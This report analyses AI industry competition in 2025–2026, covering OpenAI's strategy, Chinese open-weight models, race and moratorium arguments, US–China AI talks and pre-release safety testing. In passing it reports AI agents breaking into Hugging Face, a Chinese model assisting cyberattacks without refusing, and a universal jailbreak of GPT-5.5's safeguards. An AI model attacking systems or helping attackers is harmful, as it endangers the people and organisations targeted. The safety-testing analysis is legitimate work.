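Six current and former staff gave the New York Times a different explanation for the earlier expansion, according to DT Next. They said ChatGPT's success had given Altman a false sense of security, which allowed for distractions. Staff often learned of his plans from social media, and some had a private chat, jokingly called "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", where they worked out how to build what he had just announced. In this account, OpenAI expanded because it felt too little competition, and cut back when the pressure increased.

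According to the same article, OpenAI's head start disappeared over the 18 months before April 2026. Sora and Atlas came out near the middle of that period, when OpenAI could already see rivals catching up. Overconfidence may explain OpenAI's habit of starting many projects, but competition with Meta and Google better explains those two launches.

### Codex use and sales after the cuts

Codex grew quickly in 2026, but much of the early growth came before the cuts. Simo said in March that more than 2 million people were using it each week, about four times as many as in January, Quartz reported. Sora was still running then, so closing it can't have caused that growth.

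By July, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about two and a half times as many as four months earlier. Percentage growth was slower than at the start of the year, although OpenAI added more users. Growth often slows as a product gets bigger, so the slowdown isn't evidence that the new strategy failed. The figures also don't show how many people would have used Codex without that strategy.

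Business sales also became more important to OpenAI. In July they passed consumer sales for the first time, according to TIME's reporting in eWeek. This comparison covers only OpenAI's own revenue, so it could have happened even if OpenAI had been losing share of the business market to Anthropic.

In September, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable in the business AI spending that Ramp tracked. These are the nearest figures to a market share, but they compare two models, not everything the two companies sell. They also date from just after Astra's launch, when interest in a new model is high.

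In the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after Simo's meeting, OpenAI's total revenue rose from the previous quarter's $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew by about a third to $12.3 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures in CTech. In the third quarter, revenue grew much faster and the loss shrank.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
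|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $6.7 billion | About $10 billion | About 49% |
| Anthropic's revenue | $11.6 billion | $16.96 billion | About 46% |
| Difference | $4.9 billion | About $7 billion | |

OpenAI grew about as fast as Anthropic in the third quarter, but from a lower base, so the gap in dollars widened. Anthropic counts some sales through cloud companies more generously, which makes the gap look larger than it is but should affect the growth rates less. OpenAI's run rate then stayed flat in October and November.

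Altman gave another explanation for slow growth, saying that he had expected AI to change the economy faster and that companies and consumers had been reluctant to give up old habits. He said this after modest second-quarter results, when it suited him to blame something outside OpenAI's control. But if he was right, cutting side projects would not have helped growth much in the short run.

### Separating focus from better models

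Altman told TIME in August 2026 that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps as a company". He said it had fallen behind where it wanted to be in both product direction and pretraining, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*. His comments support the view that OpenAI had pursued the wrong products, but closing Sora could not by itself solve the pretraining problem. A coding agent depends heavily on its model, so OpenAI might have lost business customers to Anthropic even with fewer products.

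The two problems may be connected. Chips and researchers assigned to a video model are unavailable for pretraining a language model, and OpenAI's managers often moved compute between teams at short notice. But Altman did not say that side projects had caused the pretraining problem.

Several things could have contributed to OpenAI's strong third quarter. Between July and September, the company launched ChatGPT Work, cut prices to a fifth of their previous level and released GPT-6 Astra. It was also earning money from advertising. Anthropic had temporarily withdrawn its best models during the summer because of a government order. The quarterly totals do not show how much each of these helped OpenAI.

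Some of these changes probably depended on the product cuts. OpenAI merged the product and computing teams behind Codex and ChatGPT and brought Codex's abilities into ChatGPT Work, which would have been harder while the teams competed for chips. The price cut and Astra's quality are harder to trace to the closure of a video app.

Google's experience also suggests that a lab can grow with a broad product range. Gemini's share of daily chatbot users nearly tripled in six months while Google kept selling phones, video tools and much else. Google has far more money and infrastructure than OpenAI, so OpenAI might not have been able to do the same. But Gemini's growth makes it hard to argue that breadth alone had held OpenAI back.

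Cutting products let OpenAI put scarce staff and chips into products for coding and office work, and its sales to businesses later grew. It is unknown how much of that growth came from the cuts and how much from better models and lower prices.

### The delayed products came back

OpenAI returned to all the kinds of work that Altman had delayed in December 2025, although not always in the same form.

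| Delayed work | What followed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advertising | ChatGPT ads from early in the year, and in 26 more countries from 21 October |
| Health agents | Health in ChatGPT in July; agents that operate healthcare software on 16 November |
| Shopping agents | ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay for purchases, on 13 November |
| Pulse, the personal assistant | Dots, a new kind of personal assistant, on 29 September |

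The code red mainly delayed advertising, which returned within months. Shopping took longer to return. OpenAI stopped processing purchases in March, then tried again with a system it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. An agent can pay without seeing the customer's card details, and every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). OpenAI offered the system first to Pro subscribers in the United States.

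Dots can take on continuing tasks, which goes beyond Pulse's updates. A dot might notice that a television its owner bought is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and prepare a refund request for the owner to approve. OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A dot can also prepare a morning summary of decisions its owner needs to make, though OpenAI has not presented dots as a replacement for Pulse.

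The range had widened again by late 2026. OpenAI made more than 20 announcements at its developer conference in September, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Its product page then listed nine more items between 21 October and 10 November, including a cybersecurity model and a new image generator, though two of the nine only made existing products available through Amazon's cloud services. In mid-November, OpenAI announced products for healthcare and law in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* and *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026).

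Sora and Atlas, launched in 2025, were separate apps that needed their own audiences, while dots, Wallet and the health product work inside ChatGPT or alongside it. Astra for Law uses the same family of models as OpenAI's other business products. This approach fits Brockman's plan to build many uses on one line of technology, and it lets OpenAI enter new markets without all the costs of a new app.

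Sharing a model does not remove the competition for chips. A dot works continuously on a virtual computer in the cloud, even when its owner isn't using ChatGPT, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026). Because there are more than 100 million paying subscribers, even light use could require a lot of capacity. OpenAI has temporarily raised the usage limits for several plans and is letting large organisations try dots at no extra cost until 13 January 2027, after which it will charge them.

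## How Chinese competitors and the national race affect American labs

Chinese developers affect American labs through both the market and politics. They sell capable models at low prices or publish them for anyone to run, so American labs have to give customers a reason to pay more. American companies and officials also argue that slowing down would let China take the lead, and have used this argument to ask for tighter chip controls, lighter regulation and more electricity.

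### How cheap models affect American prices

Any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Several cloud providers may offer the same Chinese model, and competition between them pushes its price toward the cost of running it. OpenAI and Anthropic need to charge more than that because their sales must also pay for training the next model.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and the phone maker Xiaomi all publish models this way. Moonshot offers a half-price alternative to Claude Opus 5.5, and other open models are also cheap. The Decoder reported that in cybersecurity tests, open models matched closed ones from a few months earlier at a fraction of the cost.

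A lower price doesn't always save a customer money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model costs $1 per task and succeeds 70% of the time, while an American model costs $2 and succeeds 90% of the time. Staff have to fix each failure, and the open model fails three times as often.

| Cost of fixing one failure | Average cost per task, open model | Average cost per task, American model |
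|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.60 | $2.20 |
| $5 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $20 | $7.00 | $4.00 |

The open model is the better choice for work such as sorting emails, where a mistake does little harm, while the American model is better where a mistake is serious, as in a bank's software. Chinese competition should therefore lower the price of simple work first and give American labs a reason to concentrate on difficult work.

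It is hard to tell how much Chinese competition has lowered American prices. OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in July and September 2026, when cheap Chinese models were on sale. But they were also competing with each other for the same business customers, which would have been reason enough to cut prices.

Chinese developers still earn far less than American ones. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's was about 44 times as much. Z.ai's revenue understates its influence, because a customer who runs a free copy of its model pays Z.ai nothing but may still stop paying an American lab. Investors expect fast growth. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion in mid-July.

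The Chinese companies also release models often. Ten of them launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that NDTV cited. The five American labs averaged more per company that month, with 10 to 12 launches in total, though the two counts may differ in how they include variants of a model.

This pace limits how long an American lab can charge extra for a new ability. If open models catch up in about four months, customers can get much the same ability for less, and the lab needs something better to sell. Anthropic, which depends on new models for most of its revenue, would therefore have a commercial reason to keep releasing them even if OpenAI and Google slowed down.

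### How far behind the Chinese models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones. It combined many tests into one index and measured how much earlier closed models had reached the same level. The estimate covers open-weight models from every country, so it doesn't measure China's position specifically.

| Comparison | Estimated lag | Measured by |
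|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, overall ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Leading open-weight models, cybersecurity, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |

The cybersecurity figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the furniture test comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Furniture assembly has little strategic importance, but the result shows that the lag depends on the skill. Public tests may also make the lag look shorter than it is, because developers can train a model to do well on tests they know about.

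A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cybersecurity. In a later joint evaluation, AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 known weaknesses in software used by the Chrome browser. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with cyberattacks without refusing, according to The Decoder.

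The lag also affects how much time an American lab gains by keeping a dangerous model private. If a lab gives a new hacking ability only to people who defend computer systems, those defenders may have four to seven months to fix weaknesses before an open model has the same ability. After that, the lab's restriction protects far fewer people, because attackers can use the open model. This is a reason to use the months well, but it can also tempt a lab to conclude that restricting its model isn't worth the lost sales.

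### What DeepSeek R1 changed in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek's app soon topped Apple's American download chart, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

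That evening, Altman called R1 impressive for its price and wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward, but he didn't say which. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, as already planned. It had announced in December that the model would come out around the end of January, and Altman had repeated the plan on 17 January, three days before R1's release.

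Other changes at OpenAI are easier to connect with R1:

| Change | When | Evidence about earlier plans |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini for people who don't pay for ChatGPT | Announced 23 January, released 31 January | OpenAI had announced the model, but announced free access only after R1 |
| Output price of $4.40 per million tokens for o3-mini, 63% below o1-mini | 31 January | OpenAI gave the price at launch, so R1's influence is unclear |
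| More of the model's reasoning shown to users | 6 February | Altman promised this after R1 and gave "credit to R1 for updating us" |
| An open-weight model | Announced 31 March, released 5 August | Altman said on 31 January that OpenAI was discussing a different approach |

The clearest effect was on how much of their reasoning models show. R1 showed users its full reasoning, while OpenAI had hidden o1's, partly to stop competitors from copying it. After R1's release, OpenAI showed more, though still not the original text. Altman credited R1 for the change, which is better evidence of its influence than the order of the announcements.

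R1's effect on OpenAI's open-weight release is less certain. It probably made OpenAI take open models more seriously, but didn't make it hurry. OpenAI had not published the parameters of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In a Reddit question session on 31 January, Altman said he thought the company had been on "the wrong side of history" about open models, but added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't their highest priority. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models six months later, after postponing them twice, the second time for more safety tests.

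Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February at the same price as its previous model. In an essay published days after R1's release, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low costs roughly matched the normal fall in the cost of AI and made controls on chip exports more important. Meta was already publishing its Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that R1 had strengthened his belief in open models and that the world's standard should be American.

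R1 therefore had a clearer effect on access, openness and political arguments than on release dates. American labs also learned from it that a Chinese company could match a leading product within months, at a price low enough for their customers to notice.

### Copying models and buying chips

American labs say some Chinese developers catch up by distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, for example to make a small, cheap version of a large one. American labs object when a rival does it with their models, because their terms of service forbid it and the rival avoids much of the cost of research.

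OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By May, the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

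When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model probably included text written by other AI systems. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes because they don't have the American labs' account records or the Chinese developers' training data.

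Distillation may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder reported distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. This is plausible because a model trained on another model's answers is shown good results, but not everything the original model learned in order to produce them. If distillation does leave such gaps, tests of common tasks would make a distilled model look closer to the frontier than it is.

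Anthropic has given up revenue to keep its models from Chinese companies. In September 2025, it barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, wherever they were based. It later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The policy also made it harder for those companies to copy Claude, so it may have protected some sales.

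The American government restricts which chips Chinese developers can buy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 暗涌 (Waves) in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. His statement supports the claim that the controls slow Chinese labs down, and he made it before American companies began citing DeepSeek as a reason to tighten the controls.

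The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier model. He also said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

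Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to prevent this by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that companies with American headquarters are exempt. The rule may therefore also help American cloud companies win business in those countries. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

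### What labs have asked for

American politicians were comparing AI with an arms race before R1 appeared. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). R1 then gave the labs a concrete example of Chinese competition, and they cited it when the White House asked for advice on its AI policy in early 2025.

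| Company | Main requests to the White House, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A federal alternative to state AI laws; the right to train on copyrighted material; export policies that spread American AI; faster construction of power and data centres; more use of AI by government |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip export controls; government testing of models for national security risks; 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027; more use of AI by government |
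| Google | Export controls that burden American cloud companies less; federal law in place of state laws; copyright exceptions for training; more energy |

All three companies appealed to American leadership and asked for energy, but they disagreed about regulation and chips. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and used this to argue against a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic instead asked officials to do more testing, and later opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years.

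The government gave the companies much of what they wanted. In July 2025, it published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, which promised fewer regulations and faster permits for data centres. That summer, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December, Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

The labs' argument about China does not account for all of this. Trump's party had promised before the 2024 election to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump repealed it on the day R1 came out, before the model had attracted much attention in Washington. The labs were asking for lighter regulation from a government that already wanted it. Their argument probably mattered more for energy and chips, where the government had to choose between competing industries.

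Trump has since used the national race as a reason to reject a slowdown. He called R1 a "wake-up call" in January 2025. When Amodei and others urged the industry to slow down in September 2026, he replied that whoever wins AI, wins. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI", short for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI.

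Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Such attacks are a reason to have strong defensive tools, but they don't show that labs have to release every model quickly. A lab could give defenders a new model while it kept testing the version for everyone else.

National security concerns can also delay a release, as the US government's interventions over OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in summer 2026 showed. Officials who want America to stay ahead may still decide that a particular model is too useful to an enemy to release.

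### Whether China wants the same thing

The national argument is strongest if China is trying to build superintelligence and would continue if America stopped. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race for it. China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan that the State Council published in August 2025, gives this view some support. It sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. A government with that aim wants cheap, practical models, and open weights help spread them.

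Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek was pursuing AGI. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute argued an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

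The disagreement is partly about whether to judge China by its government or its companies. The Chinese government's view matters a great deal because it could stop a Chinese lab more easily than the US government could stop an American one. But a company may reach a dangerous capability while the government is still mainly interested in adopting AI. China's leaders could also change their minds, for example if they see the US rushing to build superintelligence.

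Rendall and colleagues have three further objections to racing. The first is that America might lose. The second is that a race could make war more likely, because each side would have less time to think in a crisis and might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. The third is that people might lose control of the winning system, in which case the country that built it would not benefit from winning.

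Defenders of racing can answer that these dangers don't disappear if only America stops. A Chinese system could escape control too, and if America had fallen behind, it would have less influence over how China built that system. This argument works against a unilateral halt, but much less well against an agreement that both countries could verify or safety tests that take only a few weeks.

### Whether the argument serves the labs

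The labs have a financial interest in the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China. Export controls weaken their cheapest competitors, a federal law may be easier to follow than 50 sets of state laws, and government contracts bring in revenue. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that the United States should take "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would also help Meta.

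The argument for beating China can easily fit a company's interests. Nvidia also wants America to win, but says selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic, which competes with those developers and doesn't sell chips, says such sales help them catch up.

Liang's complaint about chips is evidence that export controls hold DeepSeek back, as Anthropic argues, even if Anthropic benefits from them. The national argument for the copyright request is weaker. Permission to train on copyrighted books saves a lab money even if China has no effect on the race, so the argument only adds urgency to something the lab would want anyway.

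### Whether a short lag makes slowing down harder

Chinese developers' lag of about four months seems to leave American labs little room to slow down. If American labs stopped for six months while Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the Chinese developers would end up about two months ahead. If the lag were two years, American labs would still be 18 months ahead after the same pause. In this respect, the short lag strengthens the argument against American labs stopping alone.

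Chinese developers may slow down if American labs do, because they learn from American products, published research and, if the labs' accusations are correct, the answers of American models. Suppose they are four months behind and half of their progress depends on new American work. During a six-month American pause, they would gain three months instead of six and would still be a month behind. Nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on American work, and the share probably differs between companies.

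The same short lag reduces what America gains by racing. If a rival catches up within months, being first brings only a temporary advantage, unless the leader can use those months to build a lead that rivals can't close. Some writers expect this to happen if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Others cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would soon remove any advantage. People who expect a lead to become permanent will therefore value a four-month lead much more than people who expect rivals to keep catching up.

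An American lab with a four-month lead over Chinese labs could spend three more weeks testing a model and still release it well before a Chinese equivalent appeared. During those weeks, it would be more likely to lose customers to another American lab than to a Chinese one. When a lab cites China as the reason it has no time for a short test, competition with other American labs is usually the better explanation.

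### When a country would choose to pause

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. In their model, a leader and a follower each choose whether to race or pause. A country that pauses takes complete precautions. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both countries.

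The model gives a safe victory a value of 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. The harm from a catastrophe is on the same scale, so a harm of 4 means losing control is four times as bad as winning safely is good. Another number sets how reliably the more capable country wins.

Take two equally capable countries and a cost of 4. With the setting in which capability matters most, a country that races against a pausing rival has an 82% chance of winning. The paper's formulas then give one country these expected values:

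| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Country races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

A country is better off matching its rival's choice to pause or race. Racing while the rival pauses adds a risk of disaster that outweighs the better chance of winning. If the rival is racing, the danger is already there, and a country that pauses would probably lose as well. Both countries do best if both pause, but each has to trust the other to do so.

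The result depends on how harmful a catastrophe would be and on the size of the leader's lead. In the table below, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and a lead of 0.2 gives it an 88% chance.

| Leader's lead | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
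| 0.1 | Cost below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Cost below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When the two countries are equally matched, a catastrophe has to be nearly nine times as bad as victory is good before both are sure to pause. A moderate lead makes a mutual pause easier because the leader has room to be careful, but it can also tempt the follower to race past a leader that has paused. Nobody has worked out which of these cases a four-month lead corresponds to.

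Other assumptions matter as much. A country gains less from racing if capability is a less certain guide to who will win. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the figure for equal countries from 8.9 to 2.2. If instead the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory, the figure falls from 8.9 to 5.9.

The model's "pause" is also more attractive than many real moratoriums would be. When both countries pause, one of them still eventually gets a completely safe superintelligence. A real ban might last indefinitely or end before anyone had made the technology safe. The model leaves out cheating, domestic politics and any third country, and each side makes only one decision.

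Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Some of their evidence is out of date, such as Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump repealed. Several of them have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. Even so, their model is a reason to doubt that racing is always in a country's interest, because in the model that depends on how bad the country's leaders think a loss of control would be.

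### Where the talks with China stand

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Negotiators discussed AI again in September, in exchanges that China's state news agency called candid, in-depth and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At their Washington summit later that month, the two leaders announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

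ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost the same commitments from the White House, which called the technology superintelligence, and the Chinese State Council, which called it AI. Neither passage limited how capable a model could be or how fast either country could develop one.

Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same New York dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for both sides to make cooperation the main theme of the relationship and manage their differences, according to the Phoenix network's (凤凰网) Chinese-language report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

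Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reported that no written statement included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This is close to Bessent's account but broader.

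The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In the account AsiaOne relayed, Bessent didn't say that the incident channel had begun operating. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The September announcement left open some decisions needed to set up the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Triolo suggested that one example could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked the American AI platform Hugging Face.

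An incident channel could work even while the two countries compete, because neither has to slow down to use it. But each report might reveal what a country's best models can do. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thought the September results might be near the limit of what the relationship could support, since China is close enough to America in AI to believe it can catch up.

The American and Chinese governments are also building separate groups of partners. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and it soon had 37 members. The American-led Pax Silica group, which aims to make AI supply chains less dependent on China, has 26 signatories, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

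## Safety review before release

The value of a few extra weeks of testing depends on what testers could do in that time that they couldn't do in a few days.

### What testers do with more time

Testers need time to design new tests, because old ones stop being useful once models pass them easily, and a new model may have abilities that no existing test covers. OpenAI replaced two of its tests of dangerous biology with three new ones for GPT-6 Astra, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

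Outside testers often get less notice. Apollo Research, which checks models for deception, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before Anthropic launched it in February 2026. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the right experiments would take a long time, according to Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They have to rely on existing tools and seldom have time to adapt them or rerun a failed test.

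More time also lets testers repeat a test. A model doesn't behave the same way every time, so one run can miss a danger that the next would reveal. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all limit how much outsiders can use an unreleased model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). If a model does something dangerous in 2% of attempts and a tester can make 20 attempts a day, the chance of never seeing the behaviour is 67% after one day, 30% after three and 4% after eight.

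Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model two weeks later. Testing for longer doesn't solve this problem by itself. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Testers therefore need some time with the final version, even if they do most of their work on an earlier one.

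Finally, a review needs to leave time for the lab to fix what testers find and for the testers to check the fix. Britain's AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that got past its safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that AISI could not check that version itself, but does not attribute this to a lack of time.

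The number of days is only a rough measure of a test's quality. Charnock and colleagues point out that deeper access can partly make up for a short test. For example, testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers need fewer attempts to get a precise result.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models (summarized by Investing.com in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The newspaper's sources said testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

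According to the report, OpenAI had promised to test whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for example on biological data, but had done this only with older, less capable models. The company had also tested intermediate versions of its models instead of the ones it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said there was no agreed standard for tests involving further training, and that it followed best practice and described its methods openly.

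Eight sources are strong evidence that some testers had very little time, but weaker evidence of the reason, because testers may not know why managers chose a launch date. Other evidence suggests that some outside testers had more than a few days. METR spent 15 days on o3 and o4-mini according to OpenAI's system card, or "only three weeks" according to METR.

The comparison with GPT-4 has problems too. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, but its system card doesn't say how long each had access. GPT-4 was also a much bigger advance on its predecessor than most later models were on theirs, so testers had more to learn.

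### How long outside testers have had

The next table combines Chen's compilation with two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. The ranges come from the index and give the longest continuous access any outside tester had. The other figures come from Chen, except those in the last three rows.

| Model | Release | Disclosed testing time | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | "A number of weeks" | Outside groups |
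| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates | Outside experts |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days | METR |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 week | METR |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 3 to 5 weeks | Unnamed |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days or 3 weeks | METR |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | More than 5 weeks | Unnamed |
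| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than 1 week | AISI, Apollo |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days; 1 week | AISI; CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days; 1 week | AISI; CAISI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Not specified |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days; 2 to 3 weeks | SecureBio; not specified |
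| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Not disclosed | AISI |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Not disclosed | Apollo and others |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | "Limited", according to AISI | AISI |

These figures are hard to compare. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 to compile his list, then checked some entries and made corrections. He warns that the list may not represent the industry, because many models had outside tests of undisclosed length. A tester who gets access seven days before launch may also have much less than seven days to work.

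The Future of Life Institute relied partly on companies' answers to a survey. xAI, for example, reported more than five weeks of testing for Grok 4 but did not name the testers, according to the institute, so outsiders can't check the figure.

Comparisons of testing time are safer when the tester and the company stay the same. METR had 6 days with o1-preview, 7 with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5, so its time with OpenAI's models increased while competition was growing. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from 8 days for Claude Opus 4.5 to 3 working days for Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind's longest testing period also fell, from 3–5 weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2–3 weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

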